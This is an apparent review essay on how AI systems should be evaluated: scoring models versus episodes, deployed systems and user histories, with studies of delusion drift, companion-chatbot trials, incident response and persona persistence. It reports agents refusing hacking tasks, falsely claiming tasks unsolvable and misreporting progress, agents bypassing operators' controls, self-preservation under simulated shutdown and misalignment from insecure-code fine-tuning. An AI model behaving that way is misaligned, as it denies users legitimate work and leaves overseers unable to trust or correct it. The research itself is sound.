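*Transcript analysis* is the systematic study of trajectories to find out how a system behaved and why it succeeded or failed. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes an early case study of agents built on nine models. The agents attempted 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, hacking exercises in which the goal is to find a hidden string of text. The study covered 6,390 attempts, an average of ten per task for each model, and many of the transcripts were as long as a novel.

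The institute usually reports pass rates, which don't show why an agent failed. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts. Another triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up easily on difficult tasks and claimed in about 30% of their messages that the task couldn't be solved. The instructions required every agent to call a tool on each turn, but two did so less than half the time.

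These differences can be large enough to change a conclusion. If two agents each pass 35 of 100 runs, they look equally capable. But if the first made a genuine attempt in every run, while a provider's filter stopped the second in 30 of them, then the second passed half of the 70 runs it was able to attempt. It is probably the better hacker, and someone who got around the filter would find that out.

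However, the institute was reading the transcripts to learn whether the pass rates reflected each model's "true" capability, so it was using evidence about episodes to improve a claim about models. The study is a good argument for reading transcripts, but a much weaker one for scoring episodes instead of models. One of the institute's other reasons for reading transcripts better supports scoring episodes: agents with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress.

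### The same model, later in the conversation

A system's behaviour can also drift within a single conversation while its weights stay the same. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from 2025 and 2026 by researchers and developers, including OpenAI, that harmful social behaviour becomes more common as conversations get longer.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Each model received part of a conversation, ending with a user message, and wrote the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming romantic feelings for the user. The main test used stretches of up to 20 messages, and a separate analysis added earlier messages from the same conversation before these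 stretches.

When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% with the short history to 41.1% with 350 more messages. After adjusting for how often the original chatbot had already shown each behaviour, Moore and colleagues estimated that 100 extra messages raised relationship-building behaviour by about 6 percentage points and delusional behaviour by about 4. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping the user do harm.

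The measured drift depends on an imperfect judge, which was right 77.9% of the time. Its agreement with human annotators had a kappa of 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If the judge erred equally often in both directions at both conversation lengths, its mistakes would hide part of the drift, and a true difference of 20 points would appear as about 11. A judge that became less accurate as conversations got longer would be a worse problem, because it could create a difference that wasn't there.

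DelusionEval also doesn't meet the definition of interactive evaluation, because the recorded user's messages stay the same whatever the new model says. A better model might have made the conversation safer by the fifth message, and a worse one might have strengthened the delusion. The test measures how a model responds to a long conversation history that it mostly didn't help write.

Bad conversation histories are also not typical. When the researchers ran GPT-4o on the recorded conversations, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2% of the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. They expected a drop because they had picked conversations that went badly. Conversations chosen this way can show in detail how a model failed without showing how often it fails.

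The differences between models are also much larger than the drift. The rate of relationship-building behaviour ranged from 7.1% for GPT-5.4-mini to 53.4% for a version of Grok 4.20. *Lost in Delusion* found that the choice of model was the strongest predictor of safety failures and that "trajectory effects are negligible", although the turn-by-turn pattern varied sharply between models. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models on 969 opening messages and then on 229 longer conversations. The models broke the study's rules for social behaviour more often in the longer conversations, but they differed from one another in much the same way as they had on the opening messages.

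Opening messages may be enough to pick the safer model, but not to predict how much harm users will encounter. Suppose a test finds that 2% of 20-message conversations go wrong. The test can't show whether the risk stays constant or rises as conversations continue. If it stays at 2% for every 20 messages, 9.6% of 100-message conversations will go wrong (1 − 0.98⁵). If it doubles with every further 20 messages, 51% will.

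Developers can also monitor a conversation and intervene while it is happening, without retraining the model. In an experiment in *AI Psychosis* (2026), models received a score for delusional language in the user's latest message. This weakened or reversed the upward drift in several model families.

### Weeks of use

Researchers have to follow people over time to find out whether repeated use changes them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and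 problematic use.

The revised paper reports no significant effects from any of these assignments, although an earlier version had reported several. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the extra use harmed them, because lonelier people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found clearer effects by changing the model itself. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

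In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Participants were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, by about 6 points on average, and sadness grew over the month in every group. Most of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly be a reaction to the end of the trial. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for participants' psychosocial health.

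An evaluator who stopped after one session would have overestimated the long-term appeal of the warmer versions almost threefold. But Kirk and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the differences between groups are effects of the model. A supporter of model scores could therefore score each version on its results from the twentieth session. The trial shows that some questions require long observation, but it doesn't settle whether evaluators should score the model or the interaction.

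A later trial shows how effects can carry over through the user. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Participants with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people. The chat history reset after every session, so any effect that lasted between sessions was carried by the participants and not by the AI's stored memory.

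The difference is small, though, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. The sycophantic AI also made people more inclined to seek advice from an AI relative to friends and family, but this shift appeared early and then persisted, which is better evidence of a lasting effect than of a growing one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that three weeks with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health compared with three weeks of word games.

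The evidence that ordinary use gradually harms people is fairly weak, but none of these trials tested the kind of use that worries people most. Moore and colleagues drew the histories of their 18 people from a corpus of 391,562 messages, while all 981 participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial together exchanged just over 300,000. Researchers can't ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to months of intense conversation with a flattering chatbot.

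Evaluators can simulate users with another language model. Ibrahim and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on interaction harms, recommend simulation where real participants could be harmed, but they warn that simulated users can misrepresent marginalised groups and understate the differences within them. A tested system may also learn the simulator's quirks. Most importantly, a simulated user can't become dependent or lonely. Simulation can therefore show what a system does over a long exchange, which helps with the complaint that tests are static, but it can't show how the exchange affects people.

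### The proposal to evaluate histories

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) proposed that evaluators should test whole histories of use. Li, Jiang and Liu define *accumulative AI risk* as risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of interactions between users and AI. Their model is social media, where every post in a feed can be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows someone a very narrow range of views. What people see also affects what they choose next.

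Li and colleagues ask the reader to imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each time, the assistant acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible interpretation. Over many sessions, it learns which explanations the user accepts and offers more of them. They present this as an illustration and don't claim that it happens in every system.

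To test for it, an evaluator would vary the order in which the user reveals information, the pauses between sessions, the memory settings and whether the user disagrees. The evaluator would then check whether the assistant becomes more certain about an unresolved question, keeps leaving out relevant alternatives, or uses a vulnerability it inferred in one conversation to influence the user in another. The assistant should change course if the user states a different goal.

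The proposal is a position paper with no new data, but its main logical point is sound. Finding no unacceptable reply in a sample of outputs doesn't show that a system is safe for sustained use. To limit the burden of testing, Li and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the product, so that a tool for one isolated task needs much less testing than a persistent personal adviser. They also admit that looking for patterns requires keeping sensitive histories, and they want the evaluation's design to include consent, limited retention and secure access.

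It is less clear where a history ends. A booking task is over when the assistant has made the booking, but someone may talk to a companion chatbot for years. The evaluator has to choose a stopping point, and that choice can change the result, as the fall from 11 points to 4 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues shows. A harm rate "per history" therefore means little unless the length of the history is reported. Medical researchers have the same problem with death rates, so they report how long they followed their patients. Li and colleagues ask AI providers to do likewise.

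Evaluators who state the length of an interaction still have to decide how long is long enough. Observing a year of use also takes a year, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. Evaluators can save time by replaying old histories to the new model, as Moore and colleagues did, but then the new model's replies can't affect what the user does next.

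## The case for choosing the unit by the decision

The third position is that the right unit to score depends on the decision the score will inform, because different decisions depend on claims about different things. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs a claim about the weights, while an engineer deciding whether to switch off an agent that is behaving oddly needs a claim about that particular run. People who want to score the model and people who want to score the interaction both assume that one unit is right for every decision.

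Choosing the unit by the decision is compatible with much of the case for scoring persisting models and much of the case for scoring episodes, since each is right for some decisions. It only rules out using a score suited to one decision for a different one.

### Three layers of context

A forerunner of this idea is *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts safety evaluations into three layers by what evaluators examine. At the *capability* layer, evaluators study the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data and filters. At the *human interaction* layer, they study the people who use the system and how well people and system perform together. At the *systemic impact* layer, they study wider effects, such as those on the economy, trust in the media or the care a hospital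 provides.

For misinformation, evaluators can test at the capability layer whether a system produces false statements. Whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them and whether the product labels them clearly. Any damage to public knowledge depends partly on whether a society has fact-checkers and other sources that people trust.

Weidinger and colleagues took this approach from safety engineering. In industries that handled hazardous materials under tight constraints, engineers used to assess each part of a process separately and add up the results to judge the safety of the whole. That works badly where people and software interact freely, so Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient".

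Their framework is close to the third position, but it calls for evidence from all three layers, while under the third position the evidence needed depends on the decision. It also puts a model and its filters in the same layer, so it doesn't separate published weights from a protected product that runs on them, a distinction that is crucial for anyone releasing weights.

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the evaluations available in October 2023 and found few beyond the capability layer. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) made a similar complaint about the evaluation of assistants that plan and act for a user, and called for studies of groups of agents and effects on society as well as individual users.

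NIST has since taken up both layered evaluation and the idea of starting from a decision. Its ARIA programme combines model testing, attacks by human testers and field testing, which GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes as a layered approach. In August 2026 NIST published a draft of its TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), in which an organisation starts from its objectives and builds tests to suit them.

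### Releasing weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights needs to know the worst that people could do with them once the safeguards are gone. It should therefore use both capability tests run without safeguards and *uplift* studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with the model and with ordinary means such as an internet search.

Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers frequently give CAISI, the US government's evaluation centre at NIST, models with reduced or removed safeguards for tests related to national security.

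DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, shows how one test can produce figures for different decisions. Scale AI built it with the same centre, now renamed CAISSI, from 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the company tested about 30 models, which were generally 50% accurate, and the best scored about 67%. The models also answered most of the time even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

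For someone releasing weights, the accuracy figure matters much more than the willingness to answer, because whoever downloads the weights can train the refusals away. For a chatbot the developer hosts itself, both figures matter. Neither measures uplift directly, since a correct answer doesn't show that a novice could carry out the chemistry. NIST is addressing uplift separately in a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which it opened for comment on 24 November 2026. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

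A hosted product's score doesn't justify releasing the model's weights. A 99% refusal rate is a good result for the product, but it doesn't measure what the model can do without the refusals.

### Approving one clinic's assistant

A clinic's manager has the narrower question of whether this assistant, with its tools and memory, is safe enough for the clinic's patients. The unit to evaluate is the deployed system as staff will use it. The evidence should come from tasks like the clinic's own, with a memory that already holds months of notes.

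US agencies plan to test AI in a similar way before they use it. NIST is helping the General Services Administration, which handles federal purchasing, conduct "hands-on testing within real federal workflows", according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*.

The staff matter because they catch some of the assistant's mistakes. Suppose the assistant gets 10% of bookings wrong, and a receptionist who checks its work catches 95% of the errors. With 200 bookings a week, about one error gets through instead of 20. If the receptionist comes to trust the assistant and starts catching only half, 10 get through. The assistant hasn't changed, so testing it alone wouldn't reveal the increase. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the related point that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping a person but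 inadequate for working alone.

The Princeton researchers also argue that accuracy doesn't measure how predictable an agent's failures are. They tested 14 models with five attempts at each task. If two assistants each succeed in 80% of attempts at 100 booking tasks, one might always fail the same 20 tasks, so the clinic can give those to a person. The other might have a 20% chance of failing on any attempt, so the clinic can't tell which tasks to reassign. Five attempts per task would distinguish them, because the first assistant would succeed every time on 80 tasks and the second on only about 33 (100 × 0.8⁵).

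A manager who relied on the model's score could approve a risky system or reject an acceptable one. A well-behaved model may still leak records if the harness puts every patient's file into its context, and a model with dangerous hacking skills may be a reasonable choice for an assistant that can only open a calendar.

### Stopping a run in progress

When an agent is in the middle of a task, its operator has to decide whether to let it take the next step. The unit for that decision is the trajectory so far, because the operator needs to know what the agent has already done, whether any of it went beyond the instructions, and what damage the agent could do next.

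The model's record gives an operator only a starting estimate of the risk in a particular run. Suppose one run in 1,000 goes out of bounds, and a monitoring program raises an alarm in 90% of those runs and in 1% of the others. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the run is out of bounds is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. An operator who looked only at the model's record would put the chance at 0.1% and probably let the run continue. At 8%, and assuming that stopping prevents the harm, it is worth stopping if a bad run would do more than about 11 times as much harm as a needless interruption, as it surely would if the agent is about to email patients' files to a stranger.

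One alarm also does not establish that the model is unsafe, since about 92% of the alarms in this example are false.

In October 2026, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the recommended steps include shutting down undesired behaviour and confirming containment before agents resume work.

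Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Someone therefore has to decide in advance when the monitor should stop a run automatically. Choosing that rule requires error rates from many runs of the deployed system with its monitor, even though each later decision to stop a run concerns only that run.

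### Assigning responsibility after harm

After something goes wrong, people want to know why it happened and who should have prevented it. The unit is then the harmful event and the history that led to it. Suppose a clinic's assistant tells a caller about another patient's appointment. The trajectory shows what the assistant said, but investigators also need the model version, the system prompt, the memory state at that moment and a record of who controlled each. They can then rerun the call with one thing changed to see whether it contributed to the disclosure.

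Suppose the assistant leaks the appointment in 40 of 100 reruns. Investigators find a note in its memory, written by a receptionist, saying that this caller handles the whole family's appointments. Without the note, the assistant leaks in none of 100 reruns. With the note and a different model, it leaks in 38. The leaks seem to depend much more on the note than on the choice of model.

Who was at fault still depends on whose job it was to check callers' identities. The supplier may have been careless to let a note override the system prompt.

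The developer might reply that its model leaks in only one session in 1,000. Even if true, this has almost no bearing on the case, because it doesn't show what caused this leak. A bad score wouldn't prove the developer responsible either, since the same leak might have happened with a better model. But the score is relevant to whether the developer knew of a danger and failed to warn the clinic.

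Investigations like this depend on someone keeping records before the harm occurs. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change to support these investigations, including what logs should contain about a model's life cycle and about forensic evidence. Workshop participants also wanted clear responsibilities across vendors.

### Models and systems in law

European law already uses more than one unit. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is one component of an AI system, which also needs others, such as a user interface. Providers of general-purpose models must document them and give information to the businesses that build on them. If a model poses what the Act calls *systemic risk*, its provider must also evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the risks.

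For systems, the duties depend heavily on the intended purpose. An assistant that sorts emergency patients by urgency counts as high-risk, while one that only moves appointments probably does not, even if both run on the same weights. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, design it for human oversight and build in automatic logging. The organisation that uses the system must monitor it and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and those for high-risk systems start later.

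The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail on evaluating models. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) and effects. So even when the duty is to evaluate the model, the evaluation covers some of the setting in which the model operates.

NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that the Code also requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. *Internal validity* means roughly that the result doesn't merely reflect how evaluators ran the test. *External validity* means that the result holds in real-world conditions, which evaluators can't show without specifying those conditions.

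The United States has voluntary guidance instead. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NAAIMES was still citing that draft in July. The draft covers tests of language models and agents that a program runs and marks. NIST puts the evaluator's objectives before the choice of benchmark and acknowledges that these tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

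The Princeton researchers commented on the draft practice by practice. They welcomed its advice to report qualified claims and its recognition that high-stakes assessments may need to focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. But they want NIST to give reliability equal standing with model capabilities, on which the draft concentrates. They point to a definition NIST already uses, which says that a reliable item performs as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions". A clinic could adopt this definition almost unchanged, for example by requiring no disclosures to the wrong person in a month of ordinary calls. An average score on separate questions can't establish that a system meets that requirement.

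### Could a developer pick the flattering unit?

If the unit can vary, developers may choose whichever one makes them look good. In the example of the 50 clinics, if all 50 privacy violations happen at one clinic, the supplier can truthfully say that 98% of clinics had none. If each clinic has one violation, the supplier can truthfully say that 99% of sessions had none. Neither figure shows how many violations a particular clinic had, which is what an affected clinic would most want to know.

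Honest evaluators can also mislead themselves by calculating several scores and picking the best. Suppose they calculate four scores for an unsafe system, and each has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). Scores from the same episodes will usually be correlated, which lowers the figure, but picking the best of four still makes the system more likely to pass than using one score chosen in advance.

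The remedy is to declare the claim and its unit before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they recruit patients. NAAIMES already expects evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run an evaluation. For the clinic's assistant, a declaration might contain:

- **Decision:** whether the assistant may answer calls at this clinic without supervision.
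- **Unit:** the deployed system, with six months of the clinic's notes in its memory.
- **Claim:** it discloses information to the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions.
- **Evidence:** simulated calls that match the clinic's usual mix, including callers who lie about who they are.
- **Limits:** the result doesn't cover other clinics, new tools or later model versions.

This rule stops people from choosing the unit after they have seen the results. But a developer could still run private trials first and then declare a claim it already knows it can meet. The person who will rely on the score, such as a clinic's manager or a regulator, should therefore write the claim. Evaluators should also record their trial runs. NAAIMES recommends a similar record for tests that evaluators refine as they go, noting each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

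Evaluators should also report problems outside what they declared they would test. If they are looking for privacy leaks and find that the assistant gives dangerous medical advice, they should report the advice and say that they hadn't planned to test for it.

### More tests, and still one verdict

Choosing the unit by the decision also means more testing. A developer with three models, each in 20 products, has 60 deployed systems to assess. Following users for a month would add to that work, and attempting every task five times would multiply the number of test runs by five.

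Some of this work can serve several purposes. Evaluators can use one set of full trajectories to calculate failure rates per session and per clinic, and to see how the failures happened. A clinic with the same configuration as 50 others can use their results and test only what is different about its own patients and staff. But attacks on a model without safeguards, however many, won't show whether a receptionist stops checking the model's work after a month.

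In practice, evaluators will probably run the cheap tests and skip the expensive ones, so the worry about cost is reasonable. NAAIMES warns that automating the grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. If the test a decision needs doesn't exist, the people deciding should admit they are missing evidence. A score for another unit may give them a hint, but they shouldn't treat it as a replacement.

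A regulator may have to give a yes-or-no answer, but it doesn't need a single score to do so. It could set one standard for a model's weights and another for the product, and refuse approval if either fails, just as a car must pass both its brake test and its emissions test. Averaging the two results would let a product's excellent refusals offset a dangerous capability in weights that somebody might steal.

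It is easier to reach a yes-or-no answer when testing a system against declared claims about it, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observes. NTIA adds that consumer protection law often provides remedies for false claims. The claim about the clinic's assistant can be tested this way. If the true disclosure rate were 1 in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no disclosures in 3,000 independent sessions, so that result would be fairly good evidence for the claim. But sessions that share one clinic's memory may well not be independent.

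However, a company that claims very little will rarely make a false claim. NTIA also describes evaluations whose criteria don't depend on the company's claims. A regulator needs some criteria of this kind, such as a maximum rate of disclosures for every medical assistant. To set that maximum, the regulator has to decide how much harm to accept, and choosing the right unit doesn't answer that question.

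## What persists when a model is deployed

Anyone who wants to score the persisting agent has to know which thing persists, and a deployed model offers several candidates. Suppose a clinic's assistant goes by the name Ada. On Monday a patient asks Ada to move an appointment, and on Friday she returns to the same chat and asks whether the change went through. She would say that she talked to the same assistant both times, and she could mean any of these:

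- the weights, which the developer may have copied to thousands of machines
- the hardware instance, meaning the particular machines that compute the replies
- the conversation thread, which runs from her first message to her latest
- the persona, with Ada's name, manner and apparent values
- the deployed system with its memory, including the clinic's notes
- the model family, the line of versions that a developer sells under one name, such as Claude

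These usually go together, so in everyday use nobody has to choose between them. But the supplier might move the conversation to a new model version after the tenth message. The new version reads the transcript and writes the next reply, which reveals another patient's appointment. The name, chat window and history are the same, but the weights are different. Did the assistant that passed last month's safety test reveal the appointment?

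### The thing a user talks to

Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. His argument doesn't require this entity to be conscious. He gives it only *quasi-beliefs* and *quasi-desires*, which a system has if people can interpret its behaviour as though it had beliefs and desires. He accepts that this standard is easy to meet, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat has some quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

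Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his three reasons for denying that the model is what the user talks to. A model is an abstract mathematical function, which needn't be running anywhere. It stays the same throughout a conversation, while the thing the user talks to takes in what she tells it. And one model behaves so differently across contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.

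The second reason supports testing the model, since evaluators want something that stays the same between tests. The third is a problem for evaluators, because a propensity score is of little use if the propensity changes with every prompt.

Hardware is a worse candidate for what persists, because data centres in New York, Texas and California may compute successive replies in one conversation, and each machine may be working on other people's conversations at the same time. The remaining candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens, which philosophers call a *virtual instance*. Chalmers rejects this as well, because some services switch between models partway through a conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing.

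Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each receives the previous one's conversation history as its own context, according to the definition quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world although the shopper sees a single cart. On this account, Ada survives the switch to a new version because that version received her whole history.

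### What a new model doesn't inherit

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the persisting interlocutor a user seems to talk to is an illusion. Ten exchanges might involve ten copies of a model in ten data centres. He thinks that only a written record connects them, and that this is too little to make one continuing mind.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than the record connects the steps, as long as the model stays the same. As a model reads, it computes a *key* and a *value* for each token (a word or part of a word). The key works like an index entry, the value holds the information, and the model uses both when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 100 earlier tokens through 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, which makes 64,000 links of 128 numbers each.

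Some of these links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the new line, which ended with the words "starving rabbit".

If the operator changes models after the words "His hunger", the new model can't use the old model's keys and values, so it reads the transcript from the beginning and computes its own. It might well end the line with "habit". If the operator instead moves the conversation to another server running the same model, the second server rebuilds almost exactly the same internal state, including the planned word "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model probably replaces one mind with another, so they prefer the virtual instance to the thread. They accept that this is debatable, because brain surgery could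 conceivably do something similar to a person.

Congdon objects to the thread on different grounds. In principle, an operator could alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet token by token. He hasn't tried this, but he expects the reply would still be coherent. If so, coherent text is no evidence that a single thing produced it. He thinks threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens.

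If a supplier switches model versions during a conversation, an evaluator has to consider whether the risk changes, even if they set aside whether the new version is a new mind. Suppose the old version discloses private information in 0.1% of replies and the new one in 2%, regardless of what came earlier in the conversation. A conversation with 20 replies then has a 2% chance of at least one disclosure if the old version writes all of them, and a 33% chance if the new version does. If the switch comes halfway, the chance is 19% (1 − 0.999¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰). A single score for the conversation would mostly reflect when the supplier made the switch.

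### Characters made by two parties

Birch and his critics may be wrong to look for the character inside the model. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that a character such as Ada instead emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each predict what the other will do and try to be predictable in return. Several models can therefore take turns sustaining one character.

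Their case that such a character is real and has a mind depends on Daniel Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*. A pattern is real if it lets us describe something more briefly than by listing all its physical details. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it lets us predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and reliably.

This test excludes some characters. Keeling and Street describe two friends playing *Dungeons & Dragons*, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a talkative bard. Talking about the queen's anger helps to predict the game, but so does talking about the players, and it is simpler to assume two minds than four. The queen therefore doesn't qualify. Neither does Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Keeling and Street think it plausible that characters in chatbot conversations do qualify, because predictions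 based on the hardware or on how language models work are much less efficient. They take no position on whether these characters are conscious.

If they are right, Ada can survive the switch as long as the new version continues the same pattern. But a character that depends on its user is hard to score, because an evaluator who replaces the patient with a test script replaces half of what produced the character. A character can also disappear by the next message if, as Congdon points out, a user tells the model to act as a Python interpreter and output only code.

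### Looking for personas inside the model

Researchers have also found traces of personas inside models. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations, or internal activity, that tracks a character trait. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show a trait such as sycophancy, then prompt it to suppress the trait, and compare the activations. They can then strengthen or weaken the trait by shifting the activations along or against that direction.

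These directions affect behaviour far beyond the setting in which researchers find them. Models fine-tuned only on insecure code have expressed anti-human views and given violent advice, and these directions help explain why. Training appears to shift the model towards an "evil" persona that it could already adopt, which is easier than learning one narrow bad behaviour.

Beckmann and Butlin describe work in which Lu and colleagues prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. In Gemma 2 27B, 4 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. Reaching 70% took 8 dimensions in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models, the main dimension ran from roles similar to the ordinary helpful assistant to stranger characters.

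Beckmann and Butlin then ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had drawn the model into a mystical persona. They shifted the stored keys and values for the model's earlier turns by about 15% towards the assistant, without changing the transcript. They asked "who are you?" ten times with the edit and ten times without. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. A persona can therefore depend on stored activity that doesn't appear in any transcript.

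They draw two possible accounts of what a mind is from this research. A mind might be the stretch of a conversation in which one persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from helpful to malicious contains two minds. Or it might be the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, wherever that persona appears. The second account suits evaluators much better, because they could call up the same persona in a thousand conversations and measure how it behaves. A drawback of this account is that a single mind could hold contradictory beliefs if two users told it different things.

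The second account also depends on personas having fairly sharp boundaries, and the evidence for that is partial. Only one study has mapped the range of personas, and it used fairly small open models. Beckmann and Butlin call their own results preliminary.

On either account, Ada does not persist unchanged through the switch to the new version. The vectors are directions in one model's activations, so an evaluator who measured them in the old version has to find them again in the new one. The new version may play Ada just as convincingly but be much easier to push into another persona.

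### Telling a model what it is

A model's own account of what it is won't establish what persists, because a system prompt can change that account. Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues found in *The Artificial Self* (March 2026) that telling a model to draw the boundary of its identity differently can shift its behaviour as much as giving it different goals.

Simulated shutdowns suggest that what a model identifies with may affect whether it behaves harmfully. Researchers sometimes provoke hostile acts by telling a model that a successor will replace its weights. If the model identifies with those weights, replacement resembles death, and self-preservation would mean preventing the replacement. If it identifies with the model family, replacement is more like growing older.

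An assigned identity can be stable even if it is incoherent. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends a test from *The Artificial Self* in which models rate whether they would switch to another identity. Models given a contradictory identity in their system prompt sometimes preferred to keep it when offered a coherent one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a weaker version of this pattern. The ratings measure preferences between identities, not harmful acts, so stability on this test is not evidence that an identity is safe.

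Evaluators should treat a statement such as "you are the weights" or "you are this conversation" as part of the configuration and report it with the score.

### The agent that stopped being Paul

A persona can also disappear by accident. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an always-on personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automated "heartbeat" checks, the agent answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else. It also said it couldn't message its user on Discord, the chat service where the user was reading its reply.

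Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive checks had made the model gradually lose its persona. He replayed the incident and similar sequences with the persona in the system prompt on every turn, and saw no failures in 46 attempts. The cause turned out to be the harness, which inserted the persona when a session started but not when it resumed. The system prompt therefore shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the conversation history remained intact.

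He then made this defect the main variable in an experiment. Some sessions received the persona on every turn and others only on the first. Each session went through 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeat checks before a human greeting. The agent failed if it treated Paul as someone else, didn't recognise the channel, or answered with the code it used for heartbeats.

| | Persona on every turn | Persona on the first turn only |
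|---|---|---|
| Sessions with any failure | 0 of 20 | 37 of 40 |
| After a single heartbeat check | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Identified as Paul after seeming normal | 17 of 17 | 1 of 18 |

More heartbeat checks didn't make the agent more likely to lose the Paul persona. Losing the system prompt didn't always cause the failure, since the agent kept the persona in all 20 sessions where a conversation with a person that often mentioned Paul replaced the checks. Restoring the prompt brought the persona back in 10 of 10 cases.

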